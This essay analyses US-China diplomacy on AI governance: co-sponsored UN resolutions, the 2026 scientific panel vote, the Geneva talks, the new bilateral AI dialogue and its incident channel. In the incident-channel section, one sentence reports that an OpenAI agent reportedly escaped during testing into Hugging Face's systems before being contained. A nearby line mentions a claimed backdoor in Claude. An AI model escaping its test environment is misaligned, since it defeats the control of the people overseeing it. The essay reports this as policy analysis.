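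This gave the Chinese an agreed warning against "over-securitization" and a possible route off the Entity List, while the Americans kept the principle that governments may restrict goods for security reasons. But the hardest question remained open. The same advanced AI chip can train both medical and military models, so a rule that sorts chips by use requires someone to check how they are used. The delegations suggested only that governments consider technology for tracing supply chains.

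The text covered both AI safety and export controls, a combination that Western advocates of separate talks usually advise against. The delegations recommended official talks on testing methods, joint work on red lines through the UN and elsewhere, and a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts. They also explained that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so the two sides may mean different things by it. Disagreement over chips evidently did not stop these experts from agreeing about safety. Including the complaint about export controls in the same document may even have helped the Chinese delegates, since critics could not then accuse them of ignoring the issue.

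The agreement may reflect the views of the Americans who took part more than those of the US government. Several of the eight Americans came from investment, insurance, consulting or a technology trade group, and business people often prefer narrower controls. Officials who designed the restrictions might have refused the same wording, and eight months later the government extended the restrictions to AI models.

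## What did backing each other's UN resolutions achieve?

Private delegations can agree on wording that their governments would refuse to sign. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments backed each other's UN resolutions on AI, but the wording was much milder. On March 21 the 193-member General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. On July 1 it adopted a Chinese resolution, backed by the United States, on helping developing countries build up their own AI.

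Neither resolution binds any government, so anything the exchange achieved has to come from each side signing on to the other's resolution and from the wording each accepted from the other.

### How a resolution gets its sponsors

A member state usually writes the first draft of a resolution and becomes its main sponsor. In the full Assembly, the sponsor normally negotiates with other governments before formally submitting the text, according to *Action Phase*, a UN guide to the Assembly's procedures. UN staff then translate the draft into six languages and circulate it to every member.

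Other governments can co-sponsor a draft resolution. Those that sign before submission appear on the front of the draft, and an official reads out the names of those that join later just before adoption. Under United Nations guidelines, the main sponsor can choose which states to invite, and the list stays open until adoption. Delegates in the hall get a last chance to join by pressing a button.

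A government can also let a resolution pass without co-sponsoring it. The Assembly prefers to adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no government formally objects. Some governments join a consensus despite serious reservations because they would find it awkward to vote in favour. Co-sponsoring goes further than joining a consensus. The guide describes it as giving a text "strong support" and treats the co-sponsors as the owners of the draft, who decide on any revisions.

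Russia and Cuba let the March resolution pass without co-sponsoring it. American officials said they had negotiated the text with more than 120 countries, including these two, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution*.

"Ownership" overstates the role of a state that co-sponsors a resolution in the last hours, because the text is already finished. The state takes on no legal duty, but it can hardly complain afterwards that others imposed the wording on it, and other governments can quote the text back at it.

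### Who signed, and when

Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the richest countries had steered their AI initiatives away from a deeply divided UN until late 2023, when the United States changed course. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, worked from that December to win China's support. Her diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop* from the week of the vote. Developing countries secured language on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband needed for fair access to AI.

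The UN library record of the American draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists 55 initial sponsors on March 11 and includes China only among the additional sponsors. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined at the last minute. Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024) puts the final number of co-sponsors at 123.

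The United States co-sponsored China's resolution in turn in July, though accounts differ. The United Nations' *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the library record of the Chinese draft, lists the United States among the additional sponsors and cites the official record of the July 1 meeting. Bloomberg also called the United States a co-sponsor. Lederer, writing for the Associated Press, described American "support", as did *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a summary published for the American Society of International Law.

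China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution before adoption, but neither was among the other's first sponsors. The Chinese resolution's 28 first sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but no Western country. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea also joined it late. India, which had co-sponsored the American resolution, did not co-sponsor the Chinese one.

Smaller countries had less trouble with the choice. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were first sponsors of both.

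### What each side accepted

Both texts cover only civilian AI. Beyond that they overlap a good deal, and the differences are mostly of emphasis.

| Subject | American text, March 2024 | Chinese text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the service of development | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Risks | A long list of measures, including finding and reducing risks before deployment | A general acknowledgement, with a few measures against bias |
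| Human rights | Protection throughout the life of an AI system | Respect and protection, in several clauses |
| Technology transfer | Encouraged, to help developing countries | Encouraged, "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Business | National rules that support responsible innovation and investment | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Follow-up | No new rules or governing body | A report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties |

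The business clause is the closest either text comes to the chip dispute. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put the clause in its opening sentence. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls on "the international community" to promote such a business environment for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, but the clause names no country or policy.

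A Chinese diplomat can read the clause as a criticism of export controls. An American can reply that the United States restricts chips because of their military uses, which the resolution does not cover, or that the clause protects only trustworthy systems. In the preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development and global cooperation. China could apply that to American sanctions, but the United States would deny that its sanctions break any law. The United States could therefore support the resolution without giving up any export controls.

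China had to accept more American language in its own resolution than one might expect. The preamble reaffirms the March resolution and borrows the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from President Biden's executive order of the previous October. The clauses on technology transfer and joint laboratories contain the words "mutually agreed" and "voluntary", so no company has to hand anything over. The resolution also includes a call to respect intellectual property, a long-standing American demand.

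China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, but the resolution China led does not include that phrase. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that Beijing wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The resolution supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", and only an "important" one in building AI capacity. American negotiators may have insisted on the omission, or China may have weakened the text in advance to collect more signatures.

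China gave up less on human rights than it might seem when it backed the American resolution. The text, which China co-sponsored in March, says governments should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The American Society of International Law summary compares this with China's 2023 rules, which forbid generative AI from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. China did not change those rules before co-sponsoring the resolution. American support for China's resolution in July had no visible effect on US export policy either.

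The borrowed phrase still has some value as evidence, because outsiders can trace its three words from an American executive order to an American resolution, and then to a Chinese resolution that cites the American one. Few of the private dialogues can be traced so clearly in an official text.

### Two governments describe one exchange

The March *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) told Americans about nearly four months of negotiation and said that Biden had made a priority of "restoring our American leadership" at the UN. It mentioned the 120-odd co-sponsors without naming any of them, including China.

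Both governments backed the Chinese resolution, and each claimed it as an extension of its own approach. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), published in July by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described four rounds of consultations with other member states but never mentioned the United States. It said the resolution "fully embodies" the core principles of the governance initiative that Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission, said instead that negotiators had shaped the resolution to further the approach the United States had set out in March.

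Fu gave the United States more credit than Xinhua did. Lederer quotes him as "very appreciative of the positive role" it had played. He called the two resolutions complementary because the American one was more general and the Chinese one dealt with capacity. He also said he looked forward to closer cooperation.

At the same press conference he criticized a rule the US Treasury had proposed on June 21, ten days before the vote, to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and did not think they fostered an inclusive business environment. China Daily also quoted him warning that such actions could divide the world over AI standards and rules.

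Fu thus used the business clause against one of its co-sponsors on the day it was adopted. This is about the clearest evidence available of how the exchange affected China's suspicion of containment. American co-sponsorship earned public thanks from a senior Chinese diplomat but did not change his view of American policy. It may even have strengthened his complaint, because he could now judge the United States against a clause it had endorsed.

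The timing makes it hard to credit the resolutions with the warmer tone. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, between the two votes, and the two presidents had already discussed the subject. Diplomats may have backed each other's texts because relations were already improving.

### From co-sponsor to "no" vote

In August 2025, the Assembly took its next big step on AI by creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 set of commitments on technology, so neither Washington nor Beijing could present the resolution as its own. The United Nations account of the meeting shows that the resolution the United States alone voted against that day concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent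 States, a group of former Soviet republics, not AI.

In September, American diplomats began openly opposing the UN's AI effort, speaking against it in the Security Council. On February 12, 2026, the General Assembly voted on appointing the panel's 40 members, whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States strongly objected to the panel and asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

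It lost the vote 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, the United Nations reported. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter".

The American delegation must have known it would lose. The UN's procedural guide lists several reasons for forcing a vote anyway, such as showing how strongly a government feels or how defiant it is willing to be. Defiance seems the more likely reason here, since appointing scientists who serve in a personal capacity commits a member state to almost nothing, and a government that only disliked the panel could have kept quiet and ignored its reports.

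In 2024, the Biden administration co-sponsored a Chinese resolution alongside Cuba and Iran, but less than two years later the Trump administration voted against a list of scientists that none of its major allies opposed. That same month, the United States was not on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

There is no sign that China caused the change. Beijing kept supporting the UN's work on AI, and the American retreat resembles its earlier retreats from IIASA and the G20's sustainable finance group, each of which followed a change of president. The February vote gave Chinese experts another reason to doubt that American commitments outlast elections. Co-sponsorship may be especially vulnerable to a change of administration, since a new one can disown its predecessor's signature without breaking an agreement or leaving an organisation.

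### What the panel and the Dialogue did next

The panel went ahead without American support and presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, became its co-chairs, which gave Bengio a role in three of the main efforts to inform governments about AI risk: IDAIS, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel.

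Some of the report's findings suit Beijing. Tanner and colleagues cite its estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Chinese officials who complain about chip controls can now cite a UN body's figures instead of their own. The panel also argued that the AI divide concerns the ability to influence how AI develops as well as access to finished products.

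Other findings are closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. The panel found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling such systems lag behind. It also warned that governments may have no time left to act once the evidence is clear. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the science. The lack of recommendations makes the report easier for both powers to accept, but also to ignore.

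Neither power set the Dialogue's agenda, but two of its four themes echoed the 2024 resolutions. Bridging the AI divide was the main aim of the Chinese text, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was the American phrase. Both expressions were common by then, so the resolutions may have had little influence on the choice of themes. The United States sent only a working-level delegation, even though the Dialogue used its phrase.

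American companies showed more interest than their government. That July, executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic joined heads of state on a commission launched by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. At the agency's own AI summit in Geneva, China's state research academy CAICT invited organisations everywhere to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Testing is the subject that Western safety advocates care about most.

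The Dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. Panel members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At a Brookings meeting of experts on July 23, several called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. They doubted that the Assembly would produce anything substantial that September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem. The two governments did start talking that month, through their own channel.

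### China's own organisation

Beijing supports the UN and is also building a body it can lead. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted the idea later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, while the United States skipped the leaders' session.

The launch took place at the 2026 conference, which ran from July 17 to 20. Five national ministries and agencies organised the conference with the Shanghai government, and officials expected more than 1,400 guests and 140 forums. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably be headquartered in Shanghai. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

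Chinese officials presented the organisation as a partner that would help countries build their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. The experts at the Brookings meeting were sceptical. They noted that there were few high-level signatories, mostly from large emerging economies. No Western country and few African ones took part. The experts thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. Some suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

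The small African presence is awkward for Beijing, because 12 of the 28 first sponsors of its 2024 resolution were from sub-Saharan Africa. But joining an organisation is a bigger commitment than signing on to a resolution, since it may require dues and staff and visibly place a government on one side of a rivalry.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, and at the group's summit in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Participants in the Brookings meeting worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation together would reinforce the view that AI governance is a contest between two camps. In 2024 the American and Chinese UN resolutions had each attracted well over 100 countries, including the other power, but by the summer of 2026 each power was gathering around 30 countries without the other.

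Some countries still take part in both US-led and UN initiatives on AI. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, and less than two weeks later its ambassador was co-chairing the UN Dialogue, in which Washington had shown little interest.

### Is it better to keep the texts apart?

In the 2024 exchange, each government drafted its own resolution, led the negotiations on it and kept control of its subject, and the other government added its support at the end. This was not really joint convening, and it was not neutral hosting either, although the UN provided the venue and the procedure.

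Backing each other's resolutions also demanded little of either government, which limits how much anyone could learn from it. The Chinese official in the earlier worked example thinks it as likely as not that an American sponsor seeks containment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government seeking containment would co-sponsor a non-binding resolution with probability 0.85, and a sincere one with probability 0.9. The signature then lowers the official's suspicion from 0.5 to about 0.49. A refusal would have raised it to 0.6, since 15 percent of governments seeking containment would refuse and only 10 percent of sincere ones. On these numbers, the main benefit of signing was to avoid the suspicion that a refusal would have caused.

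There is still a reasonable case for keeping the texts separate. A joint resolution would have forced the two governments to decide whether safety or development came first. Jointly run bodies often settle such arguments by dropping whatever one side dislikes, as IIASA did with population. A single text might well have left out both the long American list of safety measures and the Chinese clause on business. With two texts, each subject kept a powerful sponsor, and the other power still had to publicly accept the result.

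Separate authorship also suits suspicious audiences at home. In the Israeli experiment on concessions, people thought less of their own side's offer when they heard that the adversary had accepted it. Sullivan and Xinhua did not mention the other side's acceptance, which a jointly signed text would have revealed. Brookings and CISS had a similar advantage with their two glossaries.

The arrangement also largely answers another Chinese complaint, Cai Cuihong's objection to a "closed club." The text had more than 120 sponsors from every region, many of whom had asked for changes and got them.

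Separate resolutions are also durable, because no country can withdraw from one that the Assembly has already adopted. The Chinese resolution never needed American staff or money, whereas the G20 group lost half its leadership when the US Treasury gave up its co-chairmanship. China and Zambia later followed up the Chinese resolution by hosting a high-level UN meeting on AI capacity, listed in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

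These advantages are real, but most of them come from avoiding the question behind the suspicion of containment. Neither government had to explain how it could ask for restraint, or for open markets, while treating the other's AI industry as a threat. The exchange also left no staff or committee to bring American and Chinese officials back together. The United States was still the one promoting safety, while China promoted development. When Washington lost interest in the UN, the safety resolution lost its most powerful advocate there, and China had little reason to take over.

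UN rules would allow a more demanding form of backing with few added drawbacks. A main sponsor may invite co-sponsors before it submits a draft, while the wording is still open to negotiation. If China had been named as a sponsor on the American text on March 11, its diplomats would have shared control over revisions for ten days and been accountable for the result from the start. Negotiations might have taken longer than four months, and Washington might have had to give up part of its list. But it would have been much harder for a Chinese newspaper to describe the text as American.

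## Does suspicion fade when the two governments own the agenda?

When China and the United States backed each other's resolutions, they still worked under UN rules and had to satisfy more than a hundred other governments. In their direct talks on AI, they have to satisfy only each other, and no third party invites the delegates, proposes the topics or drafts the text. These talks are therefore the fullest test of joint ownership. If the suspicion of containment were mainly about who runs a dialogue, it should weaken most in these talks.

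### A day in Geneva

In November 2023, in Woodside, California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

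MacCarthy and Schonander's contrast between American technical experts and Chinese political officials is a little too simple, because four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy. The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. The newsletter Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing put the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than the arms control department, which normally negotiates on AI governance. It concluded that China saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, while the Americans saw them as a professional exchange about risk.

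The Americans' main complaint was the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", which Geopolitechs took to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected most to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. Afterwards the two governments published separate accounts that called the discussion constructive, but they announced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs called the talks a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", though also a success of a kind, given how tense relations were.

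Joint ownership made some difference in Geneva. The Chinese delegation could complain about chips, a subject that Singapore kept out of its scientific exchanges. But the complaint produced no result, because Washington was unwilling to trade chips for safety promises.

The Chinese also doubted that the Americans were serious about safety. According to Geopolitechs, Americans at expert meetings at the time wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese were more concerned about how far American export controls would go. Chinese companies were already legally required to watermark AI content, use lawful training data and evaluate the safety of their models, while American companies had made only voluntary promises.

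### One sentence on nuclear weapons

At the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's June 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with producing the two governments' later understanding on nuclear weapons. The talks did come first, but the American account of them does not mention nuclear weapons, and experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had reached a similar understanding before the officials met. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

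The statement was also easy for a suspicious Chinese official to accept, because it doesn't take chips away from China or slow Chinese companies. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either side could still use AI in a system that warns its leaders of incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS wants the two governments to bring in Britain, France and Russia and work out more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

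### Two years without a meeting

The Geneva channel ended after the change of president. Asia Society blames its staffing, because diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it rather than technical agencies with authority over advanced models. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* offers the simpler explanation that the United States did not want the talks, as Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety.

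The second explanation is more convincing. The US government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name but still had no Chinese counterparts to meet at government level. A permanent technical staff can hardly keep a dialogue going when its political superiors think the subject is silly. Singapore's first exchange on AI safety brought American and Chinese researchers together during this gap.

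ChinaTalk attributes Washington's change of mind to Claude Mythos, a model that found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. On that account, the talks resumed because American officials had become more worried about AI. Nothing suggests that Chinese officials had become less worried about the Americans. On May 7, a week before Trump arrived in Beijing, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead China's side of any AI talks. Geopolitechs reported that the ministry had no information to give.

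### From Beijing to the first round

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to put them up while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought talks could begin in four to eight weeks.

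They took about four months. In the meantime the two governments and their companies quarrelled over almost every part of the AI industry:

- **Access to American models.** Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could repair their software. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In June came the American order restricting foreign use of Anthropic's models.
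- **Open models.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American systems, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".
- **Security.** American officials considered extra reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using it.

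Xiao described the last two disputes in early September, and thought the governments were coming to agree that AI safety mattered while trusting each other less. The dispute over open models is especially awkward for the Americans because Washington, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, encourages American companies to release open models and places no restrictions on them.

The first round of the AI dialogue finally took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong confirmed it on September 24. He mentioned it in one sentence, after a longer list of results on tariffs and investment, and did not name the participants or topics.

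It is surprising that the governments put the AI talks within the trade talks, because Western experts had advised both to keep AI safety separate from trade and export controls. The arrangement helps Beijing because Chinese officials can complain about chips in another session, whereas in Geneva those complaints took over the session on AI. But a quarrel about tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

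### One agreement, two vocabularies

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and each published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
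| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are otherwise so similar that officials must have agreed on the wording. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, though safety researchers use the word for systems far more capable than people. The White House also said the two presidents had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh but doesn't mention an agreement on the term.

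Beijing's choice of words spared Chinese officials from having to defend adopting an American president's slogan. The difference is mostly harmless in a dialogue, but it could matter in an emergency channel, where an American who reads "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might not report a failure in an ordinary model.

Neither text mentions chips, open models or limits on development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

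### What happened in November?

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

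On November 16, three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Xiao had warned in September against this timing.

Trump and Xi met on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as areas for cooperation (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

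Bessent reported the main result on AI in a television interview on November 20. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied the rule to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a major operation. Under the last version, a drone could choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.

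The Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by late November how the agreement would work. It covers a broader subject than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the commitment is vaguer.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions one. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

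The incident channel is also hard to assess. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Such a channel is needed, though. Xiao describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people contained it with the help of an open Chinese model from Z.ai. She worries more that a government might mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

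### What the Chinese side said before and after

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Experts worry about export controls and China's right to develop AI | Officials call the talks constructive and object to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The foreign ministry has nothing to say about AI talks | The ministry announces the dialogue, and experts are cautiously optimistic |
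| Washington, September 2026 | Xiao describes growing mistrust, and the Global Times attacks Amodei's plan | Beijing calls the dialogue an "important pathway" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Washington tightens chip controls | Xi asks for closer coordination, and the official account does not mention chips |

Chinese officials have clearly become warmer about the talks themselves. They complained about American restrictions in their account of Geneva but not in their account of Shenzhen, even though Washington had just added new ones. This is weaker evidence that suspicion has faded than it looks, because officials usually write more politely about a meeting between presidents than about one between diplomats. China had also just hosted the APEC summit and wanted it to look like a success.

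In The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Beijing presents the dialogue as a way to advance AI, which is nearly the opposite of a Western attempt to slow it down. Chinese officials may trust the talks more partly because the published agenda requires so little restraint from them.

Events outside the talks gave plenty of reason for suspicion. After the May summit, a Fudan University commentary observed that people in China had been watching closely for signals about chips, including whether Nvidia's Jensen Huang would join Trump's delegation. (He boarded the plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska.) Six months later in Shenzhen, the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace,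 fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

Bessent made matters worse in the interview where he announced the military agreement, by saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on human control, and he may be right. But any Chinese official who already suspected Americans of using safety as a reason to keep China behind had now heard the American in charge of the dialogue do it.

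On this evidence, joint ownership has made the talks acceptable to Beijing without changing its view of American policy. Washington was tightening its controls throughout, so the effect of joint ownership is hard to isolate. Relations might have been worse if someone else had written the agenda, or if there had been no talks.

### Why has so little come of it?

Mistrust explains much of what is missing from the published agenda, which leaves out every subject on which one side would have to give the other an advantage. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the strongest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington. Trump's remarks about guardrails also suggest mistrust, since he expects China to gain if the United States holds back.

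Mismatched delegations explain the modest results in Geneva better than those in 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng run the trade consultations, so the two sides are now represented by officials of similar rank and background. This solves only part of the problem, because neither Bessent's department nor China's commerce ministry specialises in testing AI models.

Asia Society focuses on this last difficulty in its analysis. It finds that the "expertise-authority gap" Xiao described exists between agencies inside each government as well as between companies and the state.

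The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, knows more about testing advanced models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days over past work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

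Bessent, by contrast, has the president's confidence but a small staff, in a department that has rarely dealt with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an unlikely partner for the first meetings with Beijing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since 2024, in a top-secret setting.

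China has at least as many agencies with a stake in AI as the United States, including its internet regulator, three or four ministries, the security services and the army. None has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. If CAISI brought its testing methods to the next round, it is unclear which Chinese agency could compare them with its own. Asia Society concludes that an agreement between presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" without such agencies behind it.

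The results so far fit this argument. The presidents could affirm human control of weapons without testing any models. A working incident channel needs people who can distinguish a serious failure from a minor one and who have permission to report it to a rival, and an exchange on testing needs even more. An American executive order from June 2026 makes such an exchange harder because it sets up a classified process for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, so an American delegate could not tell a Chinese counterpart where the threshold was.

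Mistrust would produce a similar pattern, however, because a government risks little by promising human control and more by sharing test results. The two explanations also reinforce each other, since a government that trusted its rival more would have more reason to build an agency for dealing with it. But mistrust cannot explain why Washington has not settled who should evaluate its own companies' models, which has little to do with China's sincerity. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years, so it is too early to call the dialogue a failure.

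### What a different convener could fix

Joint convening has already removed one source of mistrust in the official talks. Cai Cuihong objected to frameworks that Americans define alone, and China can refuse any item on the joint agenda. China could use that power better by publishing its own agenda. A neutral host would add less here, because the remaining mistrust comes mostly from American policy.

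Either design could correct the makeup of the delegations fairly easily. Joint conveners can agree before each round on the rank of the delegation leaders and on which specialists to bring. A neutral host can ask for particular expertise in its invitations, as Singapore does when it invites scientists as individuals. The neutral host has a slight advantage, since a request from Singapore for someone who can test models would not look like an American attempt to pick the Chinese team.

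Weak agencies are harder for an outside host to fix. A host could lend the dialogue a technical secretariat, as the UN Development Programme did for the G20's sustainable finance group, to keep records, compare testing methods and continue the work through a change of president. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse might be the best place to start because, as Asia Society points out, neither government wants those abilities to spread. But only Washington and Beijing can empower their own agencies to act on the secretariat's findings. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes a UN body an unlikely choice, even for a purely technical role.

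Setting up the incident channel requires less. Xiao suggests that each government start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later. That doesn't need a neutral host or a new regulator, but the two governments would have to decide which of their agencies takes the calls.
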